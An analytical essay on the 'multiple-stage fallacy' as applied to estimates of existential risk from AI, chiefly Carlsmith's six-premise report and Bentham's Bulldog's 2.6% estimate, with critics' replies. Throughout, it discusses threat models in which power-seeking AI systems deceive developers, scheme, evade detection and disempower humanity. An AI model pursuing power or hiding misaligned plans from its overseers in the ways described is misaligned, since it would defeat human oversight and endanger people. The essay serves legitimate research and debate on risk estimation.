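The person has the same evidence in every row. The direct question works well here partly by luck, because the right answer is near 50%. If the evidence supported 50% at each stage, the correct answer would be 1.6%. The stepwise answer would match it exactly, and the direct answer would be 11%.

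An estimator who suspects this bias can ask the question in more than one way and compare the answers. Large disagreements would suggest that the wording is strongly affecting the answers, though they wouldn't show which answer to trust.

### Multiplied and direct judgments compared

Costello and Watts compared the two methods by asking 62 students in Dublin about Irish weather. They dropped two students who had given the same answer to every question. Each student judged five pairs of conditions, such as cold and rainy. For each pair, the questions included the chance of each condition on a random day, the chance of both, and the chance of one on a day that had the other. Costello and Watts could then multiply a student's answers for "cold" and "rainy if cold" and compare the product with that student's answer for "cold and rainy".

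The direct answers were higher, by an average of 13 or 14 percentage points for one group of students and 10 for the other. Critics of stepwise estimates would expect this difference, but the experiment doesn't show that the products were too low, because Costello and Watts didn't compare the answers with weather records. Their model implies that the direct answers are often less accurate than the products. For example, if two independent conditions each hold on half of all days, both hold on 25% of days. If d is 10%, the model predicts that students would on average answer 50% for each condition, which multiplies to the correct 25%, but 30% for the combination.

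The model can be extended to six stages, on the assumption that people compress every answer equally, including conditional ones:

| Correct chance at each stage | Correct chance of all six | Average answers, multiplied | Average direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 74% | 40% | 69% |
| 80% | 26% | 16% | 31% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 11% |
| 20% | 0.006% | 0.03% | 10% |

Direct judgment does much better in the first row and somewhat better in the second, while multiplication does better in the last two. To choose a method on this basis, an estimator would already need a fair idea of how likely the stages are, and people disagree about those probabilities in the case of AI. The last row also shows a limit of the model, since people can give an event a probability below 10%.

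The students' answers suggest much stronger compression than this, with d at about 24%. A stage that should be given 95% would then get 74%, and six such stages would multiply to only 16%. But students answering fifty questions about the weather for course credit may be less careful than someone writing a report on AI, and the 24% figure depends on the noise model being right. Crupi and Tentori dispute the model's account of the conjunction fallacy in *Noisy probability judgment, the conjunction fallacy, and rationality* (2016).

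### Conditional judgments

Zhu and colleagues assume that people compress conditional answers like any others. Costello and Watts disagree. In their model, someone estimating how often icy days are frosty first recalls icy days and then counts the frosty ones, and can misread a day at either step. If ice is rare, many of the days recalled as icy were not actually icy.

Suppose 10% of days are icy, 10% are frosty and 9% are both, so 90% of icy days are frosty. With d at 10%, half of the days that people recall as icy had no ice. Costello and Watts's model predicts an average estimate of 46% for the chance that an icy day is frosty, while Zhu and colleagues' model predicts 82%. In the first model, people update far too little on an unlikely earlier event, which is the failure Yudkowsky described.

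The product is still nearly right because people in that model also overestimate the chance of ice, at 18% instead of 10%. Multiplying 18% by 46% gives 8.3%, and the correct answer is 9%. Correcting only the 46% would make the overall estimate worse.

Zhu and colleagues tested the two models on pairs of conditions that tend to occur together, such as icy and frosty. Their own model gave the better account of the average answers of 40 of 59 people, compared with 18 for Costello and Watts's. In another experiment with less closely related conditions, their model did better for 52 of 84 people. The results were mixed when they compared the models with the full spread of each person's answers. Overall, this is modest evidence that faulty memory does not make people update very poorly, at least for everyday events. It provides little evidence about whether people can imagine several surprising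 developments in AI and then judge the next one.

### AI forecasters and long chains

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) ran similar checks on language models in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They asked models for the probability of one event, of a second event given the first, and of both together, and did the same for chains of three events. They measured each mismatch by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the answers. They counted a mismatch as a failure if it was at least as bad as giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite 60%.

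OpenAI's o1-mini failed 41% of the two-event checks based on questions from forecasting websites and 66% of those based on news articles. For three-event checks, the failure rates were 30% and 54%, respectively. The measure ignores direction, so these figures don't show whether the products were too low or too high. Much stronger models have since replaced o1-mini.

Models that did better on the two-event check also tended to forecast more accurately, with a correlation of 0.92 on the website questions and 0.71 on the news questions. But adjusting the stages and the direct judgment until they agree may not make an estimate more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's answers to satisfy some other consistency rules, its forecasts did not reliably improve. Better forecasters may be more consistent because they understand the subject, in which case forcing the numbers to agree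 would not help.

Hardly any research tests chains of events as long as those in disputes about AI. The weather experiments use two events, and Paleka and colleagues use at most three. The tables for six stages are extrapolations from models that psychologists fitted to judgments about one or two events. Nobody knows whether people compress their sixth estimate as much as their first.

Bates's survey is a rare comparison of the two methods over six steps, though it can't show which was more accurate. It also puts a rough upper limit on compression. In both models, the average answer can't exceed 100% minus d. Bates's 42 respondents gave the step about incentives an average of 97%, so d was at most 3% for that question. If d were 3% at every stage, six stages with a true probability of 95% each would multiply to 62% instead of 74%, a much smaller error than the Dublin students' answers would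 suggest.

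## The charge against Joe Carlsmith's six-premise report on AI takeover

Psychologists have hardly tested how people judge six stages in a row, but Carlsmith had to make such judgments in 2021. His report, which he wrote at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimates the chance that power-seeking AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Each probability in it assumes that the earlier premises are true:

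1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems, meaning highly capable AI that makes plans and understands the uses of power (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will, but that still look attractive enough to use (40%).
4. Some of the systems in use seek power in unintended ways and together do more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
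5. This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. He would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't quite fit the premises.

Carlsmith's 20% doubt about incentives comes from the possibility that specialised tools will do most useful work without planning as an agent does. Yudkowsky singled out this doubt in a later attack on the report. On the third premise, Carlsmith expects it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances. But the premise concerns only the situations a system would meet in use, which its owners could limit. On the fourth, he expects smaller accidents to alarm people first, though he doubts that every company and country will respond. He gives the fifth only 40%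 because $1 trillion in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from the defeat of humanity.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10%, but he gave no new numbers for the premises. In a discussion of the original estimate under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (Carlsmith, 2021), the forum post that announced the report, he wrote that multiplying his low numbers for the premises gave about 0.1% and multiplying his high numbers gave about 40%. He also said that his best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

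### The report's own checks

Carlsmith anticipated the charge that his report commits the multiple-stage fallacy. He cites Yudkowsky's post and Kaufman's answer to it, and concedes that all three problems Yudkowsky describes could affect his estimate. As a precaution, he added an appendix that restates the argument in other forms.

One form has only three premises: people can build APS systems (65%), safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive (35%), and the dangerous ones cause an existential catastrophe by disempowering humanity (20%). The product is 4.6%. This should be no lower than the original 5.1%, because the shorter list drops the requirement for strong incentives and so covers more cases. Rounding probably explains the difference.

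The other forms list ways to avoid catastrophe. The first is that nobody can build APS systems by 2070 (35%), the second is that the incentives to build them are weak if somebody can (20%), and so on. In the six-premise version, each number is 100% minus its counterpart in the original, so the total chance of avoiding catastrophe is 95%. Carlsmith hoped this would help readers who think scepticism is always the modest choice, since it turns a doubt about catastrophe into a positive claim that someone has to defend.

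None of these versions independently tests the 5%, because Carlsmith deliberately made his numbers agree across all of them. He also admits he had got used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

### Other people's numbers

Open Philanthropy asked other researchers to review the report and give their own probabilities. Among the twelve whose reviews it published, the overall estimates range from about one in five million (Thorstad) to more than 77% (Soares), with a median of about 3%.

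Thorstad gave the third premise 0.1% and the fifth 0.5%, so he would have reached a tiny probability with a much shorter list. Lifland gave every premise after the first at least 75% and reached 30%. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, who worried about the multiple-stage fallacy, put the overall probability at 65%, although his six numbers multiply to only 44%. Using six premises doesn't lead everyone to the same small answer, but it could still have made each person's answer too low.

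Good Judgment, a company that employs forecasters with unusually accurate records, later put the premises to a group of these "superforecasters". Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, compares their median answers with his own:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% |
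| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 58% |
| 4. $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much less worried about the rest. Their median probabilities for the six premises multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of their overall estimate. Taking medians across different people could produce this gap, though critics of stepwise estimates might see it as a sign of the fallacy. Suppose three forecasters judge two premises. One gives 20% and 100%, another gives 100% and 20%, and the last gives 20% to both. The median for each premise is 20%, so the medians multiply to 4%. If each forecaster correctly multiplies their own two answers, the median result is 20%, which is five times higher.

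Carlsmith lowered his estimate only somewhat in response. The superforecasters' written arguments hadn't persuaded him much, and he wasn't sure how far to trust their record on questions about the distant future. He also saw the last premise as largely a question of ethics, where forecasting skill matters less.

### Bensinger's objection to 95% confidence

Rob Bensinger, who later helped edit Soares's post on the many routes to ruin, objected to the draft as soon as he saw its 5% estimate. That estimate implied 95% confidence that catastrophe wouldn't happen by 2070, which Bensinger thought was "an awful lot of confidence". To him, the world already looked headed for such a catastrophe. If it is, he argued, a careful study shouldn't end with 94% confidence in the wrong answer unless its method is flawed. His first guess at the flaw was the multiple-stage fallacy.

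He allowed that some claims deserve a low probability even after long study. For example, you shouldn't expect to draw a magenta ball from an urn containing balls of seventeen colours. But he wanted to know what evidence would raise Carlsmith's estimate if the present evidence didn't.

Carlsmith replied with the example of Bob, who got 99 of his last 100 predictions wrong. People should doubt his next one, even if it turns out to be right. Carlsmith said he would raise his estimate if a field as well established as climate science agreed on a higher figure, or if people who had correctly predicted similar events decades ahead gave more than 5%.

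His reply answers the general objection, since even a calibrated person will sometimes be 95% confident in the wrong answer. To find a mistake in the method, a critic has to show that the evidence available in 2021 supported a higher number. But Bensinger is right that 5% is no more cautious an estimate than 95%. Another commenter disputed this, arguing that most events as specific as an AI takeover never happen.

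Bensinger also suspected that people pick low numbers to avoid sounding like alarmists. The careers adviser 80,000 Hours had put the risk of a severe AI catastrophe within a century at 1 to 10%, but Bensinger believed most specialists would say more than 10%. He later surveyed safety researchers, and a commenter summarised their answers as about 30%, compared with about 3% for several published estimates, including Carlsmith's. The commenter thought both groups had reasons for bias, since low numbers protect a writer's reputation and people who fear AI are more likely to work on its safety. Carlsmith said he had tried not to lean either way. However, someone who adjusts their numbers to sound moderate can do so just as easily with a single overall estimate.

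### Soares's criticism of the argument's form

Soares set out a fuller case in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Soares, 2021). He found the report clear and well reasoned, and agreed that the risk was at least 5%, but thought the true figure was far higher. He blamed the low estimate partly on trying to look reasonably uncertain about every premise, which he argued pulls the answer towards about 1.5% with six premises and 12.5% with three. Carlsmith's 5% is close to the geometric mean of those two figures, 4.4%.

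This could have happened if Carlsmith felt drawn towards 1.5% when he used six premises and 12.5% when he used three, and settled on something in between to make the two versions agree. But many honest estimates would also fall in that range. His numbers don't cluster around 50% either, since the six-premise version includes 80% and 95%, and the shorter version includes 20%. To reach 5% from three premises, a person has to average about 37% on each, which requires real doubt about at least one.

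Soares had a better argument about the later premises. If the first one or two surprising events on a list happen, some underlying force is probably making all of them likely, and whoever wrote the list probably understood something important. The later premises should then get probabilities so high that splitting them into more steps would hardly lower the product.

This applies to a doubt Carlsmith describes in the report. The scenario felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he thought such visions of the future were usually wrong. He tried to allow for that in his probabilities. If that took five percentage points off each premise, it lowered the product from 8.4% to 5.1%. But the doubt should fade as the premises come true, because each one that does is evidence for the scenario. Carlsmith agreed with Soares about this and wanted to think more about what might link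 the premises.

Soares also rejected the positively phrased versions as a check on this bias. They list several ways to escape catastrophe, any one of which is enough, so someone who is reasonably uncertain about each, at 50%, will put the chance of escape at 63 in 64 with six premises and 7 in 8 with three, which is the same bias as before. He wanted Carlsmith to instead list what survival would require.

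### Soares's own six numbers

For the three-premise version, Soares gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He suspected that he had committed the fallacy himself and would get a lower answer with six premises. His quick guesses for those were 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. He took the drop as support for his suspicion and said his real estimate was above 77%, partly because catastrophe could happen in ways the premises don't cover.

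Rounding alone may explain the drop. Soares chose his six numbers in steps of five percentage points. In the shorter list, he had given 95% to everything from the use of dangerous systems to the final catastrophe. To split that evenly over two premises, he would have needed about 97.5% for each, but he could write only 95% or 100%. He wrote 95% for both, which multiplies to about 90%. This accounts for about half the drop, and the other half comes from lowering his number for the difficulty of alignment by one step, from 95% to 90%.

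Coarse rounding can still bias an estimate. Someone who hesitates to write 100% and doesn't use figures like 97% or 98% will understate every likely premise by a few percentage points. But doubling the number of premises lowered Soares's estimate by only eight points, which left it 64 points above Carlsmith's.

### Carlsmith's replies

Carlsmith answered Soares point by point. His main reply was that arguments have a "true conjunctiveness", meaning that some outcomes require many separate things to happen. Suppose someone predicts that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. Multiplying the probabilities is the right way to judge this prediction, and the tiny result is not a fallacy. A good breakdown should include all of an argument's separate requirements without adding others.

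Soares accepted that arguments differ in this way, but he thought Carlsmith had wrongly treated catastrophe, rather than survival, as the outcome with many requirements. He also thought a stepwise estimate of catastrophe would be too low unless its author was very good at raising the later probabilities, and he saw no sign of this skill in the report.

If a common factor links several premises, Carlsmith would make it a premise too. In Silver's forecast, the factor might be that Trump was a very effective campaigner. For AI, Carlsmith's candidates were a sudden jump in ability, civilisation's general incompetence at handling danger, and the possibility that Yudkowsky is right about most things. He saw little real-world connection between how hard alignment is and when powerful AI arrives. Estimates of the two would be linked mostly by whose judgment one trusts.

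He even sketched a two-premise argument of this kind, in which human-level AI arrives by 2070 and Yudkowsky and his colleagues are right that it will very probably lead to catastrophe. Suppose there is a 10% chance that they are right, and that catastrophe is then 90% likely once APS systems are possible. If they are wrong, Carlsmith's own premises make it 7.9% likely at that point. With his 65% for the first premise, the total is about 10%. Part of the increase over his own estimate would be double counting if he had already allowed for the pessimists' view when choosing his numbers.

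Carlsmith also doubted that the routes his premises left out accounted for most of the risk. Almost any story of an AI takeover includes enormous damage and the defeat of humanity, so the last three premises exclude very little. The main omissions are cases where incentives are weak, or where alignment is easy and people blunder anyway. He told Bensinger that he didn't think such cases made up more than about half of the risk. If they made up half, his 5% estimate would become 10%.

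Finally, Carlsmith thought three premises were close to the minimum: AI has to arrive, alignment has to be a real problem, and people have to fail to deal with it. Reasonable people can be unsure about each for largely separate reasons, so the suspicion that he had padded the list to lower the answer seemed wrong to him. This is a good defence of the three-premise list but a weaker one of the numbers, because he had already reached 5% with six premises when he wrote it.

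### Where the two estimates diverge

Soares's quick guesses make it possible to compare the two estimates one premise at a time:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems by 2070 | 65% | 85% | 1.3 |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 100% | 1.3 |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 90% | 2.3 |
| 4. $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 1.5 |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 95% | 2.4 |
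| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 1.1 |
| Product | 5.1% | 69% | 13 |

The third and fifth premises matter most. If Carlsmith adopted Soares's numbers for those two and kept his own for the others, his estimate would rise from 5.1% to 27%. The comparison is slightly inexact, because the class of dangerous AI Soares had in mind doesn't quite match the definition of an APS system.

Soares expects alignment to be too hard to solve between when a first team has a powerful enough system and when somebody uses one, though he doesn't expect it to be harder than any problem people have solved before. He compares hoping that it will be easy to hoping that your code has no bugs. Evolution selected humans for having children, and they still invented condoms. He also doubts that a system has to look safe before people use it. If one drew up plans to kill everybody, he would expect its developers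 to retrain it until the plans stopped appearing, even though this might only hide the problem.

Carlsmith thinks developers who saw such plans would be far more alarmed. He expects researchers to spend years working with weaker systems and learning from their failures, and armies and companies to take their time before trusting new AI with anything important. The example of evolution doesn't persuade him, because developers can look for the problem and try to prevent it. He also gives some weight to the possibility that AI systems will mostly do what people train them to do.

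The disagreement about the fifth premise is largely about warning shots, which are accidents that frighten people without killing everyone. Soares thinks these will be rare, because an AI able to do $1 trillion of damage will usually be able to kill everyone. He also thinks people would fail to respond adequately to one. By his estimate, COVID did about $10 trillion of damage, and he predicted that governments still wouldn't ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, although its benefits are doubtful and only a handful of academics defend it. AI companies would have far more money and influence than those academics.

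Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, but pointed out that much smaller disasters at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island had provoked a strong reaction against nuclear power. He imagined a rogue AI that crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it. He thought governments would respond by banning research, and might threaten to bomb countries that built large enough computing centres. Soares agreed that an event like this might change attitudes, but thought an AI powerful enough to cause it would probably be powerful enough to kill everyone.

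These examples don't justify a number as high as 95% or show that 40% is right. COVID and nuclear power suggest opposite lessons about how people respond to disasters, and neither involved an opponent that could plan. But the examples do show that Soares and Carlsmith had different expectations about AI and governments, so they would have disagreed even if neither had multiplied probabilities.

### How much of the gap comes from the method

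Carlsmith doubted that anyone who strongly disagreed with his conclusion would accept his probabilities for the premises and object only to multiplying them. This was true of Soares, Kokotajlo and Lifland, who each reached a far higher estimate and gave much higher probabilities to most of the premises. But this doesn't fully answer the charge. If Carlsmith failed to imagine the early premises coming true, his later probabilities would be too low, and a reader comparing the estimates couldn't tell that error from an ordinary difference of opinion.

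We can still estimate how much each kind of error could contribute. The first premise isn't conditional on any other, so Carlsmith can't have updated too little there. Even if it were certain that people will be able to build APS systems by 2070, his product would rise only from 5.1% to 7.9%. Guessing too close to 50% doesn't explain much either. If he pulled his answers toward the middle as much as someone who misreads one remembered case in ten, undoing this would raise the likely premises but lower the two at 40%, and the product would rise only to 5.8%.

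Updating too little at the fifth premise could matter more. Carlsmith told Soares that he was thinking of revising his 40% estimate for it, because worlds with $1 trillion of damage and worlds in which humanity loses power might overlap more than he had assumed. Raising the estimate to 80% would make the product 10.3%. This alone would be enough to explain his later revision to above 10%, although he may have had other reasons.

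Doubling the estimate again for omitted routes, the most Carlsmith would allow, gives about 21%. These corrections are generous, since he originally added only a percentage point or two for those routes. Together they quadruple his estimate, which would still have to rise nearly fourfold to reach Soares's 77%.

Kokotajlo's review implies a smaller correction. He raised his own estimate from the 44% his premises implied to 65%, which multiplies the odds by 2.4. The same change in odds would raise Carlsmith's estimate from 5.1% to about 12%. Kokotajlo may have had reasons for his 65% besides the fallacy, such as deference to other pessimists, so this figure probably overstates how much he blamed the method. A fair guess is that the method made Carlsmith's estimate too low by a factor of about two, and that most of the remaining gap comes from disagreement about alignment and about how people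 would respond to accidents.

The two kinds of dispute are hardest to separate in the fourth and fifth premises. If an AI that can do $1 trillion of damage can nearly always go on to defeat humanity, the two premises describe almost the same event, and multiplying by a separate 40% wrongly cuts the estimate by more than half. If AI accidents range widely in size, the premises are separate and Carlsmith was right to multiply. Which is true depends on how suddenly AI systems become more capable and how well people can defend themselves.

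## The charge against lower estimates of AI risk since 2025

Four years after Carlsmith's report, Yudkowsky still cited it as an example of bad reasoning. In August 2025 Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published the post *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*. He contrasted "radicals", who campaign for costly restrictions on AI, with "moderates" like himself, who try to persuade AI companies to adopt fairly cheap safety measures. He argued that moderates have an advantage in thinking clearly because their audience knows enough about AI to notice a weak argument.

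Yudkowsky replied in the comments that moderates at Open Philanthropy had believed things that "extremists" criticized at the time. His examples were a forecast that put the median date for human-level AI at 2050 and Carlsmith's "Multiple Stage Fallacy risk estimate of 5%", which, he wrote, allowed only an 80% chance that anyone would even try to build agentic AI. He thought people become moderates by believing whatever sounds reasonable to other moderates.

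Ryan Greenblatt, a colleague of Shlegeris, answered that this was false as stated. Carlsmith's 80% was the chance of strong incentives to build APS systems, which have to be far more capable than a simple AI agent. Greenblatt gave this premise about 90%, and later said 95% might be closer. He still had some doubt because another kind of AI might take over most intellectual work first, leaving little demand for APS systems by the time anyone could build them. Yudkowsky accepted the correction and said he had been posting from his phone.

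Greenblatt still agreed that the report commits the fallacy, and said he had thought so when it came out. He thought it omitted a route to catastrophe, because he believed AI could easily take over even without strong incentives to build APS systems. But correcting this changes the estimate very little. If catastrophe is just as likely without strong incentives, Carlsmith should drop the second premise, which is equivalent to raising its probability from 80% to 100%. His product then rises from 5.1% to 6.4%. The premise Yudkowsky had attacked was one of those that lowered the estimate least.

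The commenters then argued about whether Carlsmith's mistake should have been obvious in 2021. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, compared it to an error in a published proof, which mathematicians may notice only after somebody finds a counterexample, even though a careful reader could have found it earlier. Another commenter, who hadn't found these questions obvious at the time, replied that people should give credit for a correct prediction and ignore later claims that it was easy.

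If the premise about incentives proves true, someone who gave it 100% will deserve only slightly more credit than Carlsmith, by a ratio of 1.25 to 1. Yudkowsky's comment also didn't meet the standard set by Wentworth's comparison. A critic of a proof has to identify the faulty step, and the step Yudkowsky identified wasn't in the report.

### Bentham's Bulldog's defence

Bentham's Bulldog expected to be accused of the multiple-stage fallacy when he reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He reached his 2.6% risk estimate by multiplying the chances that five safeguards would fail. He gave a 10% chance that nobody builds superintelligent agents, 70% that ordinary training aligns them, 70% that better methods do, 60% that people shut them down after a near miss, and 20% that AI can't defeat humanity anyway.

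In a footnote, he accepts that people can make this error, but adds that they also make the opposite one, the conjunction fallacy. His main defence is that his numbers are conditional. He contrasts his case with Silver's, arguing that a candidate who had passed three stages would very probably pass the rest, whereas a misaligned AI that had given no warning might still be unable to kill everyone.

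Some details support his claim to have been careful. He first gave AI a 70% chance of being able to defeat humanity, partly because he thought an advanced model could run only in a data centre. When he learned that a personal computer might soon be enough, he raised the figure to 80%, which moved the product from 2.3% to 2.6%. He also decided against adding a sixth safeguard to cover reasons he hadn't thought of, though a motivated sceptic would probably have added one.

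In *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Max Harms, Yudkowsky's colleague, grants that the review avoids the most obvious mistakes, but says that telling yourself a number is conditional doesn't make it conditional. He argues that the estimate has all three problems on Yudkowsky's list.

### The outside view at each stage

Taking an outside view means judging a case by how similar cases turned out, or by what other well-informed people think, instead of reasoning from its details. Bentham's Bulldog knew that several people he respects put the risk far above his own estimate of 2.6%. He answered that if he took the outside view on each step, many would still be uncertain, so his final figure would stay about the same. He pointed out that even someone who found the details too hard and assigned 50% to each of the five steps would get only 1 in 32, or 3.1%.

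Harms thinks the charge is meant to prevent exactly this kind of move. He parodies it with an argument that turns a 99% chance of surviving each year into a 63% chance of doom over a century. In the parody, he imagines being asked about 2093 and replying that he doesn't know much about that year, but that 99% feels like a reasonable outside view.

This can go badly wrong. Suppose there is a 98% chance that superintelligence is permanently safe and a 2% chance that it is dangerous. If it is dangerous, it has a 50% chance of killing everyone each year. The chance of surviving the first year is then 99%, but the chance of surviving the whole century is about 98%. Anyone still alive in 2093 would have very good reason to think the AI was safe. The 63% figure would be correct if the danger were the same every year regardless of what had happened before. The parody therefore shows that an estimator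 can't reuse one year's number for another without considering what people would have learned in between, but it doesn't discredit multiplication.

Bentham's Bulldog argues separately for each safeguard's chance of failing, with figures from 30% to 90%, rather than reusing a number in this way. Harms's objection therefore doesn't affect how Bentham's Bulldog reached 2.6%, but it does undermine how he defended that figure against higher ones, because the answer of 1 in 32 depends entirely on having five stages.

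He could have allowed for the disagreement once, at the end. In the review he asks whether he is really confident, at odds of ten to one, that Shulman's 20% is unreasonable. If he gave a one-in-eleven chance that 20% is right and otherwise kept his own figure, his estimate would be 4.2%.

### Reasons that count twice

Harms's evidence of insufficient updating is better for the second and third safeguards. Bentham's Bulldog expects ordinary training to work largely because of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers people prefer. The third safeguard, better methods, matters only if ordinary training has failed. Yet his reasons for expecting better methods to succeed include using reinforcement learning to direct an AI's drives and training it in many environments, and if those techniques had been enough, the third safeguard would not be needed.

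This is an error of method, and someone who shared all of Bentham's Bulldog's opinions about AI should still correct it. But only some of his reasons are repeats. He also hopes that researchers will learn to read an AI's internal workings, build a lie detector for it, test it in fake situations that it mistakes for real ones, and use weaker AI to help with alignment research. Harms replies that catching an AI scheming doesn't fix the problem, and that people would struggle to check the work of an assistant they couldn't trust. Those objections are about AI, and Bentham's Bulldog could reject them without changing how he estimates.

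A commenter called 1a3orn later pointed out that Bentham's Bulldog had used "RLHF" loosely, to mean the ordinary alignment methods companies use now. Harms checked with Bentham's Bulldog and conceded the point. This weakens part of Harms's attack on the second safeguard, such as his argument that companies might hardly use RLHF when they build superintelligence. But it also makes the double counting worse, because the second safeguard now includes more methods, which leaves fewer for the third.

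Harms suggests treating the two safeguards as one, with a 91% chance of success. The product is still 2.6%, because two 30% chances of failure multiply to 9%. Combining them is useful because Bentham's Bulldog must then consider whether he believes there is a 91% chance that someone solves alignment in time and every developer who matters uses the solution. If he put that chance at 80%, his overall estimate would be 5.8%.

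The last safeguard has a similar fault. Bentham's Bulldog thinks AI might be unable to kill everyone, partly because it would need to run many experiments and couldn't hide them. But by that stage people have already failed either to catch the AI or to stop it, so Harms asks why it would matter if they saw the experiments. He is right, but even if AI were certain to be able to defeat humanity, the product would rise only to 3.2%.

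### Five steps to a shutdown

The fourth safeguard, given a 60% chance, is that people respond to a near miss by shutting dangerous AI down. Harms divides this into five requirements: the AI has to be frightening, and people have to notice, join forces against it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. He quotes Bentham's Bulldog's own remark that five things with an 80% chance each have only about a one in three chance of all happening, and calls the 60% "insanely overconfident".

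Harms is now making a stepwise estimate himself, and his own objection could be raised against it. His five requirements are closely linked. Governments that have joined forces against an AI must have noticed it, and if they have just won a fight with one, they seem more likely to agree on a ban. To reach 60%, the requirements need to average 90% each, which isn't outlandish for events this closely linked. Harms may have quoted the remark mainly to tease his opponent, but it is the only calculation he offers against the 60%. Accepting his figure of one in three would raise the estimate of catastrophe to 4.4%.

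The rest of the disagreement about this safeguard is political and doesn't depend on how anyone multiplies probabilities. Bentham's Bulldog told Harms that the first murder by an AI, or a long-running criminal enterprise, might be a sufficient warning, and his review cites the reaction against nuclear power after Chernobyl. Harms answers that countries are still building nuclear plants. He thinks governments would more likely close civilian AI projects and race one another to build superintelligence under state control.

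### Routes outside the five stages

Harms also lists several routes that he thinks the estimate omits. One is misuse, which Bentham's Bulldog had deliberately put in a separate estimate of about 8%. Another is a single rogue AI that holds humanity hostage with a weapon able to kill everyone, even though most AI systems are aligned. The estimate already covers this second route. In the wording that Harms and Bentham's Bulldog agreed on, ordinary training succeeds only if the resulting systems pose no existential threat, so a rogue AI like this would mean that the second safeguard had failed. Harms's example is therefore a reason to think that the 70% is too high.

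Gradual disempowerment is harder to fit into the list, because it could happen even if ordinary training worked. Bentham's Bulldog's numbers give a 63% chance that someone builds superintelligence and ordinary training works. If one in twenty of those futures still ended with humanity permanently powerless, that would add 3.2 percentage points to his estimate, more than doubling it, unless he meant his separate 8% to cover such cases.

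Harms also mentions unknown dangers and says that the story in which humans stay in power could fail in many ways. One commenter replied that the argument for catastrophe is the one with many requirements, and that we would be saved if any of them failed. This reply is logically sound if the list of requirements is right, which Harms was questioning.

### Harms's two-stage alternative

Harms would use two stages instead of five. The first is whether people build superintelligence, since a warning might stop them, and the second is whether things turn out fine if they do build it. He wants to treat bans separately because the book's title is a conditional claim, and expecting governments to ban superintelligence doesn't mean disagreeing that building it would kill everyone.

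This describes the dispute more clearly, but it doesn't change the total. If a shutdown after a near miss counts as not building superintelligence, Bentham's Bulldog's numbers imply a 15% chance that people don't build it. In the other 85% of cases, the chance of catastrophe is 3.0%, so the total is still 2.6%.

The 3.0% is low partly because those cases include many in which the AI was aligned and nobody had any reason to shut it down. The book warns about what would happen if people went ahead regardless. If someone builds superintelligence and shutting it down is not an option, the same numbers give a risk of 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 7.2%. Harms writes that anyone who puts the risk below 5%, if superintelligence is built, is overconfident or uninformed. Bentham's Bulldog's estimate is below that threshold at 3.0% but above it at 7.2%.

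Using fewer stages doesn't remove the temptation to guess, either. Someone who guessed 50% for both of Harms's stages would get 25%, eight times the roughly 3% they would get by guessing 50% for each of five stages.

### Recalculating the 2.6%

The table shows how much these objections matter by changing one input at a time and then combining the changes. The sizes of the changes are illustrative, except that the one-in-three chance of a shutdown is Harms's figure, and the probability that AI could defeat humanity is set to 100%, the most that objection could add.

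| Change | What it corrects | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 2.6% |
| Better methods have a 40% chance of working, not 70% | Double counting | 5.2% |
| AI can certainly defeat humanity | Insufficient updating | 3.2% |
| One in twenty futures with successful training still ends in disempowerment | Omitted route | 5.7% |
| Ordinary training has a 40% chance of working, not 70% | A premise about AI | 5.2% |
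| People have a one in three chance of shutting AI down, not 60% | A premise about politics | 4.4% |
| The first three changes together | | 9.6% |
| All five changes together | | 24% |

Correcting the method and the list could plausibly raise the estimate to about 10%, close to the figure Bentham's Bulldog quotes for Toby Ord. Harms thinks Bentham's Bulldog's own views should put him closer to Ord. To go much higher, Bentham's Bulldog would have to change his mind about alignment or governments. Even with all five changes, the estimate is far below the authors' confidence that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone.

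### The charge on a podcast, and an eleven-stage estimate

The charge came up again in *His P(Doom) Is Only 2.6%*, a February 2026 episode of the podcast Doom Debates. The host, Liron Shapira, challenged Bentham's Bulldog's calculation as a possible "Type 2 Conjunction Fallacy", another name for the multiple-stage fallacy. In a comment under Harms's post, written before the episode came out, Shapira said he had warned his guest that the fallacy was "a huge trap" and that arguments like his almost never work. He also admitted that, unlike Harms, he hadn't been able to identify what was wrong with the stages. A general suspicion is a reason to examine the stages, but Bentham's Bulldog couldn't correct his estimate until somebody told him which number was wrong.

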